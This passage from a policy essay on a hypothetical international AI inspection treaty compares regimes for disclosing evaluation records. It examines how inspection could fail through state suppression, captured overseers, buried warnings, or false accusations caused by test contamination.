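| After a month | Other governments know if the council tells them | The public knows the verdict and the country | Outside teams have published their own tests |
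| After a year | Nothing further is due | The public can read the reasons, dissents and any correction | Officials have to justify again what they still withhold |
| After ten years | Nothing further is due | Most of the file opens | Nearly all withheld records open |
| Who may object | Member governments; the company only through Washington | Governments, the company and dissenting inspectors | Anyone |
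| Who can correct an error | The technical body or the council, subject to a veto | The panel, which must publish the correction | Anyone can point it out, but someone still has to rule on it |

Thirty days gives inspectors time to repeat the test with new tasks. Ten years is a sensible default for releasing letters, votes and ordinary test records. The World Bank releases transcripts of its board meetings after the same delay. Many of the officials involved in the inspections would still be alive to answer questions. If the inspectorate had published a cryptographic commitment to the file on the first day, readers could also check that nobody had rewritten it.

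The method that produced the model needs a different rule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Suppose that Redfield's method cuts the computing needed for training to a ninth. If research elsewhere continued at that pace, everyone else would catch up in about two years, and publishing the method after ten years would do little harm. But an agreement that stopped such research would also stop others from catching up, so the better the agreement worked, the longer the method would have to stay secret.

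The panel could renew the secrecy of a dangerous method for five years at a time, and publish a list of what it had renewed and why. If nobody acts before the deadline, most other records should open automatically, but a dangerous method should stay closed because releasing it through a clerical error could do permanent damage.

### Four ways to fail

Suppose Washington wants to keep the finding quiet. If only governments can see it, Washington will probably succeed unless Beijing speaks up, and many Americans would not believe Beijing. A panel could publish the finding, but Washington might withhold evidence or money the next time. To reduce that risk, the treaty could let the panel announce that a state had withheld evidence, and could require its budget to be paid several years in advance. The finding would be hardest to suppress in an open system, because people around the world would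 already have copies of the records. Washington could still disconnect Redfield from the public database, but everyone would notice.

Overseers can also grow too close to the inspectorate. A small panel is most at risk because it relies on inspectors to explain their work, as intelligence committees rely on the agencies they oversee. METR faces a similar problem with AI companies. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* discloses that companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure use. A reviewer who will need access again has a reason to soften criticism. Panel members would have less reason to do so if they served one long term and had a legal right to the inspectorate's files.

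The draft treaty has two rival governments independently check the inspectorate's work, and rivals are less likely to become friendly with it. Open records would make any small group of overseers less important. But few people could understand those records, and some of those people would hope to work for the companies.

The head of the inspectorate might bury a true warning because she thinks the evidence is too weak or the consequences too serious. To do so under the draft treaty, she would have to deceive two governments that receive the raw data. The panel would also receive the warning, because overruled findings go to it automatically. An inspector could also report her to the technical body or to a member government. The draft forbids retaliation for such a report, cancels secrecy agreements that would prevent it, and requires members to offer asylum. It doesn't protect an inspector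 who goes to a newspaper.

In an open system the warning would be somewhere in the records, but a comment in *ai 2040 plan a thread* objects that the people in charge can still explain evidence away. The planners also concede that companies might avoid tests if they could not hide embarrassing results. Warnings with large consequences are even more tempting to bury. Existential Risk Observatory's *new ai safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty under which states pause AI when safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. Testers who knew that their report could stop an industry would come under great pressure to soften it.

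The remaining failure is a false accusation, which could have happened at Redfield if the ten tasks had leaked into the training data. Under the draft treaty, the company has to let inspectors see all the training data for a large run, so they could find the overlap between that data and the tasks if they thought to look. The company couldn't prove the overlap without seeing the tasks, and would have to persuade Washington to object. A mistake could get people killed, because a state may attack a data centre on "credible evidence" without first getting the council's approval.

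Openness would let outsiders retest the model, unless officials had already closed access to it as too dangerous. But the accusation would publicly name the site from the first day, and a frightened government might act before anyone finished a retest. The panel may read both the tasks and the training data, so it could compare them. It could also let a cleared expert for the company do the same, and order a new test before publishing anything. If the mistake was discovered only later, the panel would have to publish the correction as prominently as the accusation.
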